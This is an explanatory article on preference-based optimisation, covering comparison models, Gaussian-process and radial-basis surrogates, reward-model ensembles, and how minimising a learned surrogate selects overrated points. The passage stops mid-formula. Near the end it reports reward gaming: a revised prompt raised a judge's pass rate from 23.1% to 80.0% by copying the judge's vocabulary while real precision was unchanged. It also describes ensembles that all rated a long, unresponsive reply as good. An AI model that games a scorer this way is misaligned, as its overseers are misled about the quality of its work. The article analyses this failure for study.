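# Choosing the next pair to compare in preference-based optimisation, and the risks of optimising a learned surrogate directly

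## Optimising when a person can only compare two options

Preference-based optimisation is a family of methods for finding the option a person likes best when they cannot score options but can pick the better of two. A computer uses the answers so far to choose what to show next. Engineers tune controllers this way and designers tune images, usually with a few dozen answers. Companies that train language models use thousands of answers of the same kind.

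*Preference-based MPC calibration* (Zhu, Bemporad and Piga, 2020) applied the idea to a simulated self-driving car that had to hold its lane at 50 km/h and then overtake a slower vehicle. Several times a second its controller predicted the car's path over the next few moments and solved for the best steering and speed, a technique called model predictive control. Five settings governed this, including how often the controller recomputed, how far ahead it looked and how heavily it penalised abrupt changes of steering. Zhu played the engineer. After each 15-second simulation she compared plots of the new run with plots of the best run so far and chose one. In one comparison she preferred a run with slightly rougher steering to one with large sideways movements, which could take the car into the other lane.

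After 50 simulations and 49 comparisons, she had a controller that she and her co-authors called satisfactory. This is weak evidence of quality, because they were judging their own method. It is more telling that the team had tried several times to write a scoring function for the same task, so that a computer could do the whole job, and had failed to find one that worked. On another task, controlling a chemical reactor, they did find a scoring function after several rounds of trial and error. An automatic search using it performed about as well as the comparisons, so the benefit of comparing was that it saved the work of finding the function.

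### Why ask for a comparison

Asking the person for marks out of ten would also avoid the formula, but people's use of a rating scale drifts over time, so a seven at the start of a session may not be a seven at the end. *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007), a paper on helping artists tune computer graphics, makes this objection. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) cites prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of human choice, for the claim that people judge differences better than absolute magnitudes. *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions* (Bemporad and Piga, 2019) notes that two options are easier to handle than many. That paper introduced GLISp, the algorithm that tuned the car.

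However, a comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a score, being a whole number on a scale, can carry more. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows that, as answers accumulate, the error in the estimated qualities shrinks at the same rate with either kind of answer, up to a constant factor. The choice therefore depends on how noisy a single answer is. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments on a variety of tasks in which scores were often much noisier per answer, and comparisons gave more accurate estimates when their noise was low enough.

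In recent small studies, comparing options seems reliably faster than rating them, and it usually makes judges agree more, though that gain depends on the task and the person. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings under matched conditions and agreed more when comparing than when scoring in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and criterion. The gain was largest for the overall judgement and smallest for colour, which fits the idea that comparison helps most where the criterion is vague. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judging image captions were both faster and more consistent with one another when they compared. The results were mixed in the art survey in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), where a handful of raters took 7.5 to 13.9 seconds over comparisons and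 25 to 29 over ratings, but some of them agreed with the others more under direct rating.

### Utility, cost and surrogate

A candidate is any option that the person can see and judge, such as a parameter setting, a design or a piece of text. The methods assume that the person's choices depend on a latent utility, an unobserved score u(x) for every candidate x that is higher for the candidates the person prefers. The surrogate is a model of that utility, fitted to the person's answers. The computer can evaluate it for any candidate with very little computation, which matters when a real trial means running a car or a chemical plant. The incumbent is the best candidate so far, and the acquisition rule is the formula or procedure that picks the next candidates to compare.

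Some methods minimise a cost instead of maximising a utility. The cost is the utility with its sign reversed, so the two problems are the same.

A person's choices may not fit any utility function, but *GLISp-r* (Previtali, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which they do. The person must be able to compare any two candidates. The preferences must be transitive, so that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. They must also be continuous, meaning that a small enough change to a candidate does not overturn a strict preference. Under these conditions, a continuous utility function exists by a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu. If the allowed range of candidates is also closed and bounded, a best candidate exists. People sometimes break these conditions, for example by answering the same question differently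 on different days.

### From a utility gap to an answer

The theory began in 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone tried to explain why a person comparing the same two weights, shades of grey or specimens of handwriting twice may answer differently. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he proposed that each specimen produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. In the simplest version of his law, which he called Case V, the impressions of all specimens vary by the same amount.

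Case V leads to what statisticians call the probit model. For candidates A and B it gives

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / σ )

where σ is the size of the noise and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The other standard choice, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, replaces the bell curve with the logistic function:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(u(A) − u(B)) / σ ) )

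In both models, two options with equal utility each have a 50% chance of winning, and the better option's chance approaches 100% as the gap in utility widens. With a gap of 1 in A's favour and σ set to 1, the logistic model gives A about a 73% chance of winning, and the probit model about 84%.

Most of that difference comes from units. Multiplying the gap by 1.7 before putting it into the logistic formula gives 84.6%, and the two curves then stay within about a percentage point of each other everywhere. Papers also differ in where they add the noise. The probit formula above, in the form Shah and colleagues use, adds it to the difference between the two candidates. Brochu and colleagues add separate noise to each candidate, as does *PABBO* (2025), a more recent method. This increases the spread of the difference by a factor of √2, so the same gap of 1 gives 76%. Noise levels from different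 papers therefore can't be compared without first checking where each paper adds the noise.

The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) uses the term "link function" for the curve that turns the utility gap between two options into the probability that one is preferred. Whichever curve is used, the probability depends only on the gap. Adding 100 to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot show whether the best candidate is good in absolute terms. For example, comparing bad controllers produces the same kind of data as comparing excellent ones.

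GLISp records each answer as better, worse or about the same. Without using probabilities, it fits a surrogate that ranks the candidates to match those answers, with some slack for answers that contradict each other.

### The query loop

In the driving case the procedure ran as follows.

1. The software drew ten settings at random, spread evenly along the range of each parameter, and simulated the car with each. Zhu compared the runs.
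2. It fitted a surrogate: a smooth function of the five settings that agreed, as far as possible, with her answers.
3. The acquisition rule used the surrogate to pick one new setting.
4. The software simulated the car with that setting, and Zhu compared the result with the incumbent. If she preferred the new run, its setting became the incumbent.
5. The software refitted the surrogate with the extra answer and went back to step 3, until it had used up its budget of 50 simulations.
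6. It returned the best setting.

Fifty runs make 1,225 possible pairs, and Zhu judged 49 of them. That is enough to find the best run if preferences are transitive, because a run that beats the incumbent should also beat everything the incumbent has beaten. With so few comparisons, though, one careless answer can replace the incumbent with a worse run.

Methods differ in how they choose each pair and which setting they return at the end. GLISp always keeps the incumbent in the pair, so its rule chooses only the other candidate. González and colleagues let the rule choose both, which allows more informative comparisons but doubles the number of dimensions to search. According to *Regularized GLISp for sensor-guided human-in-the-loop optimization* (2025), GLISp can return either the best setting tested or the surrogate's best point, which the person may never have seen. González and colleagues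 return the candidate with the highest average predicted chance of beating the others.

Step 3 is the hard part because it has two conflicting aims. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) defines exploitation as sampling where an improvement on the best observation so far is likely, and exploration as sampling where uncertainty is high. For the car, exploitation would mean trying small variations on settings that Zhu had already liked. Exploration might mean trying a controller with a very long look-ahead because no run had tested one yet. Zhu and colleagues warn that a rule that only exploits can easily miss the best setting, and a rule that gives exploration too much weight covers the whole range regardless of the person's answers.

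### Three reasons to ask

How much to explore and which pairs to compare depend on how the answers will be used. The goal may be to find one excellent candidate, to estimate the person's utility accurately over the whole range, or to collect answers for training another model.

Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh argued that finding one good candidate should be treated as a problem of its own. Methods for learning from comparisons already existed, but much of the work on choosing the questions aimed to learn the whole utility function. For an artist adjusting the look of a material, the three argued, the problem is "one of optimization, not regression". Accuracy matters near the function's maximum, and questions about options the artist would never use waste her time.

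The test used five people and images of 38 materials. In each trial the person had a target image and clicked on whichever of two pictures looked more like it, until the target itself came up. The computer randomly chose which rule selected the pictures, and neither the participants nor the experimenter knew which one was running. A rule that favoured likely improvements, known as expected improvement, needed 8.56 clicks on average over 50 trials. A rule that showed the image about which the surrogate was most uncertain needed 17.87, hardly better than the 18.40 for a random, evenly spread selection. However, matching a picture on the screen is easier than searching for a look one has only in mind. The paper partly concedes this by calling the task unrealistic as a test of the interface. In simulations with six parameters, neither the improvement rule nor the uncertainty rule came close to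 finding the optimum within 50 questions, though the improvement rule did better.

Ten years later González and colleagues gave the approach its present name, preferential Bayesian optimisation. ("PBO" can stand for this or for preference-based optimisation in general.) Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a mean and an uncertainty at every point. They wanted to combine this with work on duelling bandits, in which an algorithm learns from repeated comparisons between options, usually from a finite list. The bandit methods they tested treated every option as unrelated to its neighbours. On one two-dimensional test function, such a method took 4,000 comparisons to nearly settle, and González and colleagues compared its result with what their own method proposed after 200. The simulated answers came from the same logistic model that their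 surrogate assumed, which helped their method. But the main reason it needed fewer comparisons would also apply with real people. When similar candidates have similar utilities, an answer about one is also evidence about the other. *DT-PBO* (2025) still divides the field into these two approaches.

Learning the whole utility function is a different task from finding the best option. A market researcher, for example, may need to know how far apart the unpopular products are, and then comparing two poor candidates is as useful as comparing two good ones. Shah and colleagues studied how to estimate the quality of all d items from pairs fixed in advance. If the comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs, the squared error grows in proportion to d²/n, where n is the number of comparisons. Comparing every item with one central item does as well, up to a constant. Arranging the items in a chain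 and comparing only neighbours is much worse. In the worst case the error is at least of order d³/n, so the chain needs roughly d times as many answers for the same accuracy. In preference-based optimisation, Previtali and colleagues say, the surrogate's predictive accuracy is not the main concern, because its only purpose is to guide the search.

When comparisons are collected as training data, the people who make them may never receive a winning candidate. The two studies of art and image captions collected comparisons to train models that predict human judgements, which requires questions that resemble the items the model will later be applied to. Reward models, the neural-network surrogates that developers use to train language models, are also first trained to predict human judgements, but developers then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Accuracy near the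 top of the function therefore matters again, because a reward model that is accurate on average can still be wrong there.

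## How the surrogate is fitted, and what it says where there are no data

Suppose a person is tuning one setting that runs from 0 to 10. They have tried 0, 1 and 3, and they preferred 1 to both of the others. A surrogate is fitted to these two answers and represents a cost, so lower is better. It returns a number for 8, even though nobody has tried anything above 3, because it is defined over the whole range. How it computes that number depends on the type of surrogate. Preferential Bayesian optimisation usually uses a Gaussian process, GLISp uses radial basis functions, and developers of language models use reward models.

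### What comparisons cannot fix

No set of comparisons can determine the zero or the scale of the utility, so every method has to fix both by convention. The zero is arbitrary because each answer depends only on the difference between two utilities.

The scale of the utility is also arbitrary. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024) point out in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* that if a person never makes mistakes, the answers reveal only the order of the candidates, and any function that keeps this order fits them equally well. Mistakes add some information about the size of the gaps in utility, since people make more of them when two candidates are close. But in the probit model the chance of each answer depends on (u(A) − u(B))/σ, and doubling both the utilities and the noise σ leaves this ratio unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show that a gap is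 three times the noise, but not the size of either.

In practice, authors simply choose a value for the noise. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, set the noise variance to ½, which makes the divisor in their version of the probit formula 1. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, set σ to 1 when working out the effect of a further answer, because rescaling the utility can compensate for any other value.

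### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process begins with a prior, a probability distribution over utility functions that holds before the person has answered anything. Its mean is usually zero everywhere. A formula called the kernel gives the covariance between the utilities of any two candidates. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp( −(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²) )

where s² is the variance of the utility at any one point and ℓ, the length-scale, controls how quickly the resemblance between candidates fades with distance. Two candidates one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61. At three length-scales it is 0.01.

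The likelihood of each answer is its probability under the probit model for given utilities. The posterior is the prior multiplied by all the likelihoods, rescaled so that the total probability is 1.

Because the kernel correlates the utilities of neighbouring candidates, the posterior also predicts preferences for pairs that the person has never compared. In a simulated example from Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial, Alice's favourite room temperature depends on whether she is exercising, working or relaxing, so her utility has three peaks between 10 and 25 degrees. After 19 comparisons, none involving 18 degrees, the posterior was uncertain whether she would prefer 20 degrees to 18. After 40, it gave a probability of nearly 1 that she would, although she had still not compared the two.

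The posterior is not Gaussian because the likelihood of a comparison is S-shaped. It is close to 0 where the loser has much higher utility than the winner, and close to 1 where the winner has much higher utility. Multiplying the bell-shaped prior by this curve removes most of one side and barely changes the other, so the result is lopsided. If the person gave noisy scores instead, the likelihood of each score would be a bell curve. The product of two bell curves is another bell curve, so the posterior would be Gaussian and have an exact formula.

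Most software replaces this lopsided distribution with a Gaussian. Laplace's approximation finds the posterior's highest point and puts a Gaussian there with the same curvature. Variational inference searches for the Gaussian closest to the posterior, usually as measured by KL divergence.

Benavoli and colleagues proved that the exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process, which has extra parameters for lopsidedness. To sample from it, the computer adds an ordinary Gaussian draw to a draw from a Gaussian restricted to values that agree with the answers. The restricted draw takes most of the computation, but it does not depend on the candidate being predicted, so the computer can reuse it for every candidate the acquisition rule considers.

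Laplace's approximation can make the surrogate less accurate and the search less effective. In a one-dimensional test with seven comparisons, Benavoli and colleagues gave the exact and Laplace versions the same prior, with settings that suited Laplace. Near the function's maximum, the Laplace version still placed both the average utility and the range of plausible utilities far too low. They then ran both versions on six standard test functions with one to six parameters, repeating each run 20 times with 100 comparisons per run. The exact version did better with every acquisition rule they tried and took less computing time. The answers came from formulas, not people, so the size of the gain for a real user is unknown. Gaussian approximations remain common. Wu and Gardner assume one, even though their paper derives an exact formula for the effect of one further answer.

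The likelihood above also treats the error in each answer as independent of the others, which may matter more in practice than the choice of approximation. Sometimes the same noise affects every comparison that includes a candidate, for example if there was a draught on the day Alice tried a particular temperature. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated 80 comparisons with such noise. The standard model fitted the noise as if it were part of the utility and underestimated the uncertainty. They got a better estimate by giving each candidate a noise term shared across all its comparisons. Shared noise is a risk for any procedure that repeatedly compares new candidates with one recorded run of the incumbent, because a single lucky run can win many comparisons.

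**Far from the data.** Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, give the formulas for predicting a new candidate x\* when the utilities g at the tested candidates X are known:

mean = m(x\*) + k(x\*, X) k(X, X)⁻¹ (g − m(X))

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k(x\*, X) k(X, X)⁻¹ k(X, x\*)

Here m is the prior mean. Comparisons leave g uncertain, so the full prediction averages over its plausible values. Far from every sample, k(x\*, X) is almost zero, so both corrections vanish, leaving only the prior mean and variance. Uncertainty therefore grows with distance from the data, but only up to the prior variance.

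For the setting from 0 to 10, suppose the length-scale, prior variance and noise level are all 1. After two answers, the exact posterior gives setting 1, the winner, a mean cost of −0.61. Its standard deviation is 0.89, only slightly below the prior value of 1. At 8 the mean is 0.00 and the standard deviation 1.00, the same as before the person answered anything, so the mean there reflects only the prior. The posterior probability that 8 has a lower cost than 1 is 33%, compared with 18% for 3, which has already lost to 1.

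This depends on the length-scale. If it were 5 instead of 1, setting 8 would be only one length-scale from the nearest sample, and the two answers would affect the prediction there. The usual choice is the length-scale that maximises the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the model as a whole assigns to the observed answers. With few answers, very different length-scales can fit about equally well, so the model's stated uncertainty may be too high or too low.

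### Radial basis functions

GLISp starts from the same comparisons but looks for a function that satisfies them as constraints. Its surrogate is a weighted sum of terms, one for each sample:

f(x) = β₁ φ(εd₁) + … + β_N φ(εd_N)

where dᵢ is the distance from x to sample i. The function φ is the radial basis function. One of the options that Bemporad and Piga list is the inverse quadratic, φ(εd) = 1/(1 + (εd)²), a bump that equals 1 at the sample and fades with distance. A larger ε makes the bump narrower.

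Once ε is fixed, only the weights β are unknown. GLISp finds them by solving

minimise Σ cₕeₕ + (λ/2) Σ βᵢ²

subject to f(loser) − f(winner) ≥ margin − eₕ and eₕ ≥ 0, for every answer h.

The margin is the least amount by which the loser's cost should exceed the winner's. When the person answers "about the same", the constraint instead keeps the two costs within one margin of each other. The slack eₕ is the amount by which the fit misses answer h, and cₕ is the penalty per unit of slack. If someone prefers A to B on Monday and B to A on Tuesday, no function can satisfy both answers. The program still has a solution, but with a margin of 1 the two slacks must add up to at least 2, and both are penalised.

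The λ term penalises large weights. When λ is positive, the fitting problem is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly, and it has exactly one solution. When λ is zero, it is a linear program, which may have many solutions.

For the running example, take the basis 1/(1 + d²), a margin of 1, and a λ small enough that the fit needs no slack. The basis equals 0.5 between samples 0 and 1, 0.2 between 1 and 3, and 0.1 between 0 and 3. The two answers become

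0.5β₀ − 0.5β₁ − 0.1β₃ ≥ 1

−0.4β₀ − 0.8β₁ + 0.8β₃ ≥ 1

and the smallest weights that satisfy them are β₀ = 0.7, β₁ = −1.35 and β₃ = 0.25. The fitted costs are:

| Setting | Fitted cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | lost to 1 |
| 1 | −0.95 | beat 0 and 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | lost to 1 |
| 8 | −0.007 | none |

Even at the tested settings, some of this comes from the method. The gap between the winner and the losers is exactly 1 because that is the margin. The person never compared 0 and 3, so their tie comes from the weight penalty.

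At 8 the surrogate's value is 0.7/65 − 1.35/50 + 0.25/26, or about −0.007. This is slightly better than the fitted costs at 0 and 3, but no answer supports it. All three bumps are close to zero at 8, so any moderate weights give a value close to zero there.

A different basis would give a very different value at setting 8. Bemporad and Piga also list the thin plate spline, d² log d, which grows with distance. Fitted to the same two answers, with the same margin and again the smallest weights, it gives costs of 1.39, 0.39 and 1.39 at the samples and about 26 at setting 8, which makes 8 look far worse than anything the person has tried.

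The free zero also causes trouble here. With the original basis, some weights raise the fitted cost at all three samples by exactly 10 and satisfy both answers just as well. But they raise the cost at 8 only to about 0.52, so 8 looks far better than the winner, whose cost is now 9.05. The weight penalty rules this solution out, but nothing in a linear program without the penalty does.

The program does not determine the width ε, so GLISp chooses it by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each of a range of widths, it sets aside one answer at a time, fits the surrogate to the rest and checks whether the surrogate predicts the missing answer. It keeps the width with the most correct predictions. GLISp never sets aside answers that involve the incumbent, because the surrogate is mainly used to predict comparisons with the incumbent. In the example both answers involve the incumbent, so neither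 can be used for testing and the width of 1 is a guess.

A fitted cost from GLISp comes without a standard deviation. Bemporad and Piga derive a probability that a new candidate will beat the incumbent by interpreting the quadratic program as a maximum-likelihood fit of a probabilistic model. However, that probability depends only on the difference between the two fitted costs, not on how close the candidate is to any sample. With every cₕ set to 1, their formula gives setting 8 a 7% chance of beating the incumbent and setting 3 a 6% chance. These percentages are not comparable with the Gaussian process's, because the formula also allows for ties. But the formula hardly separates an untested setting from one that had already lost, whereas the Gaussian process separated them clearly. GLISp can compensate by including a separate term for distance from past samples in its acquisition rule.

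### Reward models with several heads

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, so its inputs are text instead of a few numbers. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) build theirs on a frozen language model, one whose parameters no longer change. The language model converts the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its internal representation at the last word or word fragment. Several small neural networks, called heads, each convert this list into a score. The mean of the scores is the estimated reward, and their standard deviation is the estimated uncertainty.

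Training adjusts only the heads. For each one it minimises the average over all answers of

−log s( r(winner) − r(loser) ) + γ ( r(winner) + r(loser) )²

plus ζ times the squared distance between the head's parameters and their random starting values. Here s is the logistic function, so the first term is the Bradley-Terry model again: it is small when the head scores the winner well above the loser.

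The γ term deals with the arbitrary zero point of each head's scores. Suppose one head scores two responses 2 and 1, and another scores them 102 and 101. Both heads prefer the first response by the same margin, yet the standard deviation of their scores for each response is about 71. The γ term penalises the sum of each head's scores, which pushes both heads towards 0.5 and −0.5 and removes the false disagreement. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) use the same remedy in *Helping or Herding?*, and note that a reward model can add a different constant for every prompt without changing its fit, which makes the median or the minimum across several models meaningless. An average is less sensitive to these constants. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates such offsets, which change the scores for a whole prompt but not which response ranks highest, from errors that vary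 between responses.

The ζ term keeps the heads different by tying each one to its own random starting point. Without it, the heads could become near-copies of one another, with a spread close to zero everywhere, because they are all trained on the same answers. Far from the data, where the answers do not constrain the heads, each tends to stay near its starting point, so their scores differ and the spread is wide. This resembles the growing uncertainty of a Gaussian process, but no formula guarantees that the spread will widen.

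The spread in the predicted rewards for two responses gives a range for the probability that a judge prefers one to the other. Melikidze and colleagues bound each reward by its mean plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation. If the bounds are 0.5 to 1.5 for response A and 0 to 1 for response B, A's reward could be anywhere from 0.5 lower than B's to 1.5 higher, so the probability that a judge prefers A is between 38% and 82%.

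### When the heads agree and are wrong

A wide spread between the heads' scores is a useful warning of error, but a narrow one is weaker evidence of accuracy. The error of head k is b + eₖ, where b is common to all the heads and eₖ is its own. The spread measures only the eₖ, so it does not detect b. Adding more heads averages out the eₖ, but the mean score settles on a value that is still wrong by b.

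Heads on one frozen network can make the same errors because they share its representations. If the network gives two responses almost the same representation, every head will give them almost the same score, however different they are to a reader. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a language model trained on the average of n ensemble members approaches the best achievable true reward, with a shortfall that shrinks like 1/√n, when the members' errors have no common bias. The paper also shows that the ensemble converges to the biased average if the members share a bias.

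The best direct evidence comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who trained language models from scratch to control what the reward models had in common. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained five language models that differed only in their random seed. They then turned each one into five reward models, again varying only the seed. The 25 reward models at each size performed almost identically on held-out comparisons like those they were trained on. In a task on summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models were right 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

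The reward models' differences appeared when one model picked the best of several new responses and the others scored its choice. Those built from the same language model as the picker also rated the choice highly, but those built from a different one rated it significantly lower, and the gap did not close as the models got larger. Given 16 responses, two reward models built from different language models disagreed about the best one more than half the time.

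Those experiments retrained whole networks. Heads on a frozen network have even more in common, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence that they are right. Starting the ensemble members from different language models reduces the problem but does not remove it. Eisenstein and colleagues give an example of a long, unresponsive reply that every member of an ensemble rated as good.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of attaching uncertainty to a reward model. One of its measures is the share of test pairs on which the model is confidently wrong, meaning that it ranks the wrong response higher and the two responses' reward ranges do not overlap. The size and initialisation of the underlying model mattered most. The paper suggests that most earlier work could have done better by starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling instead of a general-purpose one. That fits the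 argument about common errors, since all the heads share the starting network.

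## Why minimising the surrogate directly goes wrong

The simplest acquisition rule uses nothing but the surrogate. Bemporad and Piga describe the procedure before proposing their own:

1. Find the setting with the lowest fitted cost in the allowed range.
2. Ask the person to compare it with the incumbent.
3. Refit the surrogate with the new answer.
4. Go back to step 1.

They warn that minimising the surrogate directly "may easily miss the global minimum", a failure that people who optimise with surrogates have long known about.

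In the example with a setting from 0 to 10, the person has tried 0, 1 and 3, and preferred 1 to both others. Suppose their true cost has two valleys, a shallow one around 1 and a deeper one around 8. With the inverse quadratic basis, the fitted cost is lowest at about 1.10, where it is −0.966, compared with −0.95 at the incumbent. Step 1 therefore proposes 1.10. The person then has to compare 1.10 with 1, and probably answers "about the same". Refitted with the same width and margin, the surrogate is lowest at about 1.12, which becomes the next proposal. The fitted cost at 8 has moved from −0.007 to −0.02, still far above the minimum.

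These answers give no information about setting 8. Someone with a single valley around 1 would have given the same answers, and the procedure would be working well for them. A Gaussian process doesn't help if the rule uses only its mean, which is lowest slightly to the right of the winner. The mean does not reflect the 33% chance that 8 is better.

### Overrated and underrated regions

A surrogate can rate an untested region too well or too badly, and the procedure corrects only the first of these errors.

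The fit without a weight penalty, which raised the cost at all three samples by 10, is an example of overrating a region. Its lowest point in the range is at 10, as far as possible from every sample, so step 1 would propose 10. If the person preferred the incumbent, the refit would have to give 10 a higher cost than the incumbent, so one question would correct the error. The error would also have been useful, because it led the search to a new region.

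Setting 8 in the original fit shows the opposite error. Its true cost is lower than the incumbent's, but its fitted cost is higher, so it is never the surrogate's minimum and the person never tries it. A fitted cost only slightly above the surrogate's minimum is enough to exclude a setting in this way. Refitting can shift the fitted cost at 8 by accident, as it did here, but no answer corrects it because the person never compares that setting.

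While comparisons continue, the main danger is missing the best region. Each region that the surrogate overrates still uses up a comparison, and with many parameters there may be more such regions than comparisons available.

When someone optimises a surrogate and uses the result without asking the user anything further, the optimiser picks a point the surrogate overrates and the error goes uncorrected. That point can be worse than the one the user started with, whereas missing the optimum usually still leaves them with a decent option. Any optimisation against a fixed scorer carries this risk, including training a language model against a fixed reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example from a production system. A revised prompt raised the share of a model's explanations that passed a judge's check from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's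 preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

### The same failure with measured values

Engineers had already run into this problem with functions they could measure. They call a surrogate fitted to measured values a response surface. Jones (2001), in *A Taxonomy of Global Optimization Methods Based on Response Surfaces*, tries seven ways of using one, mostly on one-dimensional functions. Two of the seven follow the naive procedure, with a measurement in place of the comparison. They minimise the surface, measure the function at that minimum, refit the surface and repeat.

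One of these two methods fits a quadratic. In Jones's example, the function has two valleys, and the lowest point of the parabola fitted to eight starting measurements is not close to either. Measuring the function there hardly changes the parabola, so the next proposal is almost the same, and further rounds bring no improvement. More data would not help, because a parabola has only one valley.

The other method uses a surface that passes through every measurement, such as a cubic spline. This surface does become more accurate with more data. On the same function, the method locates the right-hand valley very precisely by the third round but misses the deeper valley on the left.

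The search can also stop at a point that is not a local minimum of the function. In another of Jones's examples, the surface is lowest exactly at a point already measured, so measuring there again adds nothing. An exact match is unlikely, but a rule that stops the search when the proposed point is close enough to an old one could have the same result. Jones suggests measuring a little to each side, which forces the surface to have the right slope there. Alexandrov and colleagues combined this idea with a limit on how far each step can go from the best point so far, and proved that their method reaches a point where the function is flat. Jones points out that this point may still be a saddle point or a flat spot on a slope.

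The slope is harder to check with comparisons than with measurements. Two nearby measurements give a slope if the noise is small, but someone comparing 1 with 0.9 and then with 1.1 may not notice any difference.

These methods fail to find the global minimum because nothing makes them return to neglected parts of the range. Jones cites Törn and Žilinskas's theorem that any method guaranteed to find the global optimum of every continuous function must eventually sample arbitrarily close to every point. If a search leaves a gap, there is another continuous function that matches the first everywhere outside the gap but has a lower minimum inside it. The search would get the same data, make the same choices and miss that minimum. Previtali and colleagues apply the same requirement to comparisons. Nobody can sample densely with 50 trials, so the theorem doesn't predict how well a method will do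 on a real budget. But it does show that a rule needs something to move it away from the incumbent's neighbourhood, such as a bonus for distance from past samples.

The surrogate's uncertainty could provide that reason, but an unlucky sample can make the uncertainty wrong too. Jones's extreme case is a sine wave whose samples all fall on the crests. Every measurement is 1, so the fitted Gaussian process has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0, and it predicts no chance of improvement anywhere. In a milder example, the search used a seemingly very cautious rule, minimising the prediction minus five standard errors. The early samples made the function look smooth and kept the standard errors tiny. Two more measurements increased the standard errors, but not enough to bring the search back to the region containing the global minimum.

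### The optimiser's curse

Minimising the surrogate also tends to select overrated points when its predictions are right on average. In terms of utility rather than cost, suppose each candidate's prediction is its true utility plus a random error that averages zero. The candidate with the highest prediction tends to have a large positive error, so its prediction is too high on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis.

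Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let u be true utility and û predicted utility. Let i be the candidate with the highest prediction and j the candidate with the highest true utility. Then

ûᵢ − uᵢ ≥ ûᵢ − uⱼ ≥ ûⱼ − uⱼ

The first inequality holds because j is truly at least as good as i, and the second because i has the higher prediction. The errors do not affect which candidate is truly best, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side is the disappointment with the chosen candidate, and its average therefore cannot be negative.

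The size of the disappointment depends on how many candidates there are. If they are all worth 0 and the errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the top prediction averages:

| Number of candidates | Average top prediction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |

The growth is slow, but searches over several parameters have many candidates. As a rough guide, two settings count as separate candidates when they are at least one length-scale apart. If each parameter's range is ten length-scales wide, there are about 10 candidates with one parameter and about 100,000 with five. With 100,000 independent candidates, the top prediction would average about 4.4.

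The optimiser's curse is weaker when candidates share errors. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, so on average the chosen option looks better than it is. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so there is no bias. In preference-based optimisation, an error common to all candidates does not matter, because only differences in utility have meaning. The curse inflates the chosen candidate's predicted advantage over the incumbent.

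When all the candidates are equally good, the curse causes disappointment but not a bad choice. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. With a spacing of one standard deviation of the error, the average disappointment was 0.54 and the best option had the highest estimate 73% of the time. With a spacing of three standard deviations, the figures were 0.07 and 98%. The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. An error in the original simulation had understated the disappointment, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54 at a spacing of one.

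The choice itself suffers most when some predictions are much noisier than others. Suppose 10 candidates are worth 0.5 and have prediction errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while 100 candidates are worth 0 and have prediction errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest prediction is 0.65 in the first group and 2.51 in the second. The chance that the highest prediction overall comes from the first group is less than one in a billion. Picking the candidate with the highest prediction therefore almost always gives one worth 0 instead of 0.5, even though the predictions for the 10 better candidates are accurate.

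In a preference-based search, the poorly measured candidates are the ones far from any sample, so the risk depends on what the surrogate predicts there. A Gaussian process's mean and an inverse quadratic surrogate both flatten out, so they rarely predict an exceptionally good value far from the samples. This is why the naive procedure stayed near 1 in the running example. A thin plate spline does not flatten out, and a reward model may give almost any score to an unfamiliar response, so both are more exposed to the curse.

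### What a posterior corrects

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each prediction as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior. If the prior for each candidate's utility is normal with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the prediction û has an error with standard deviation s, the posterior mean is

μ + w(û − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

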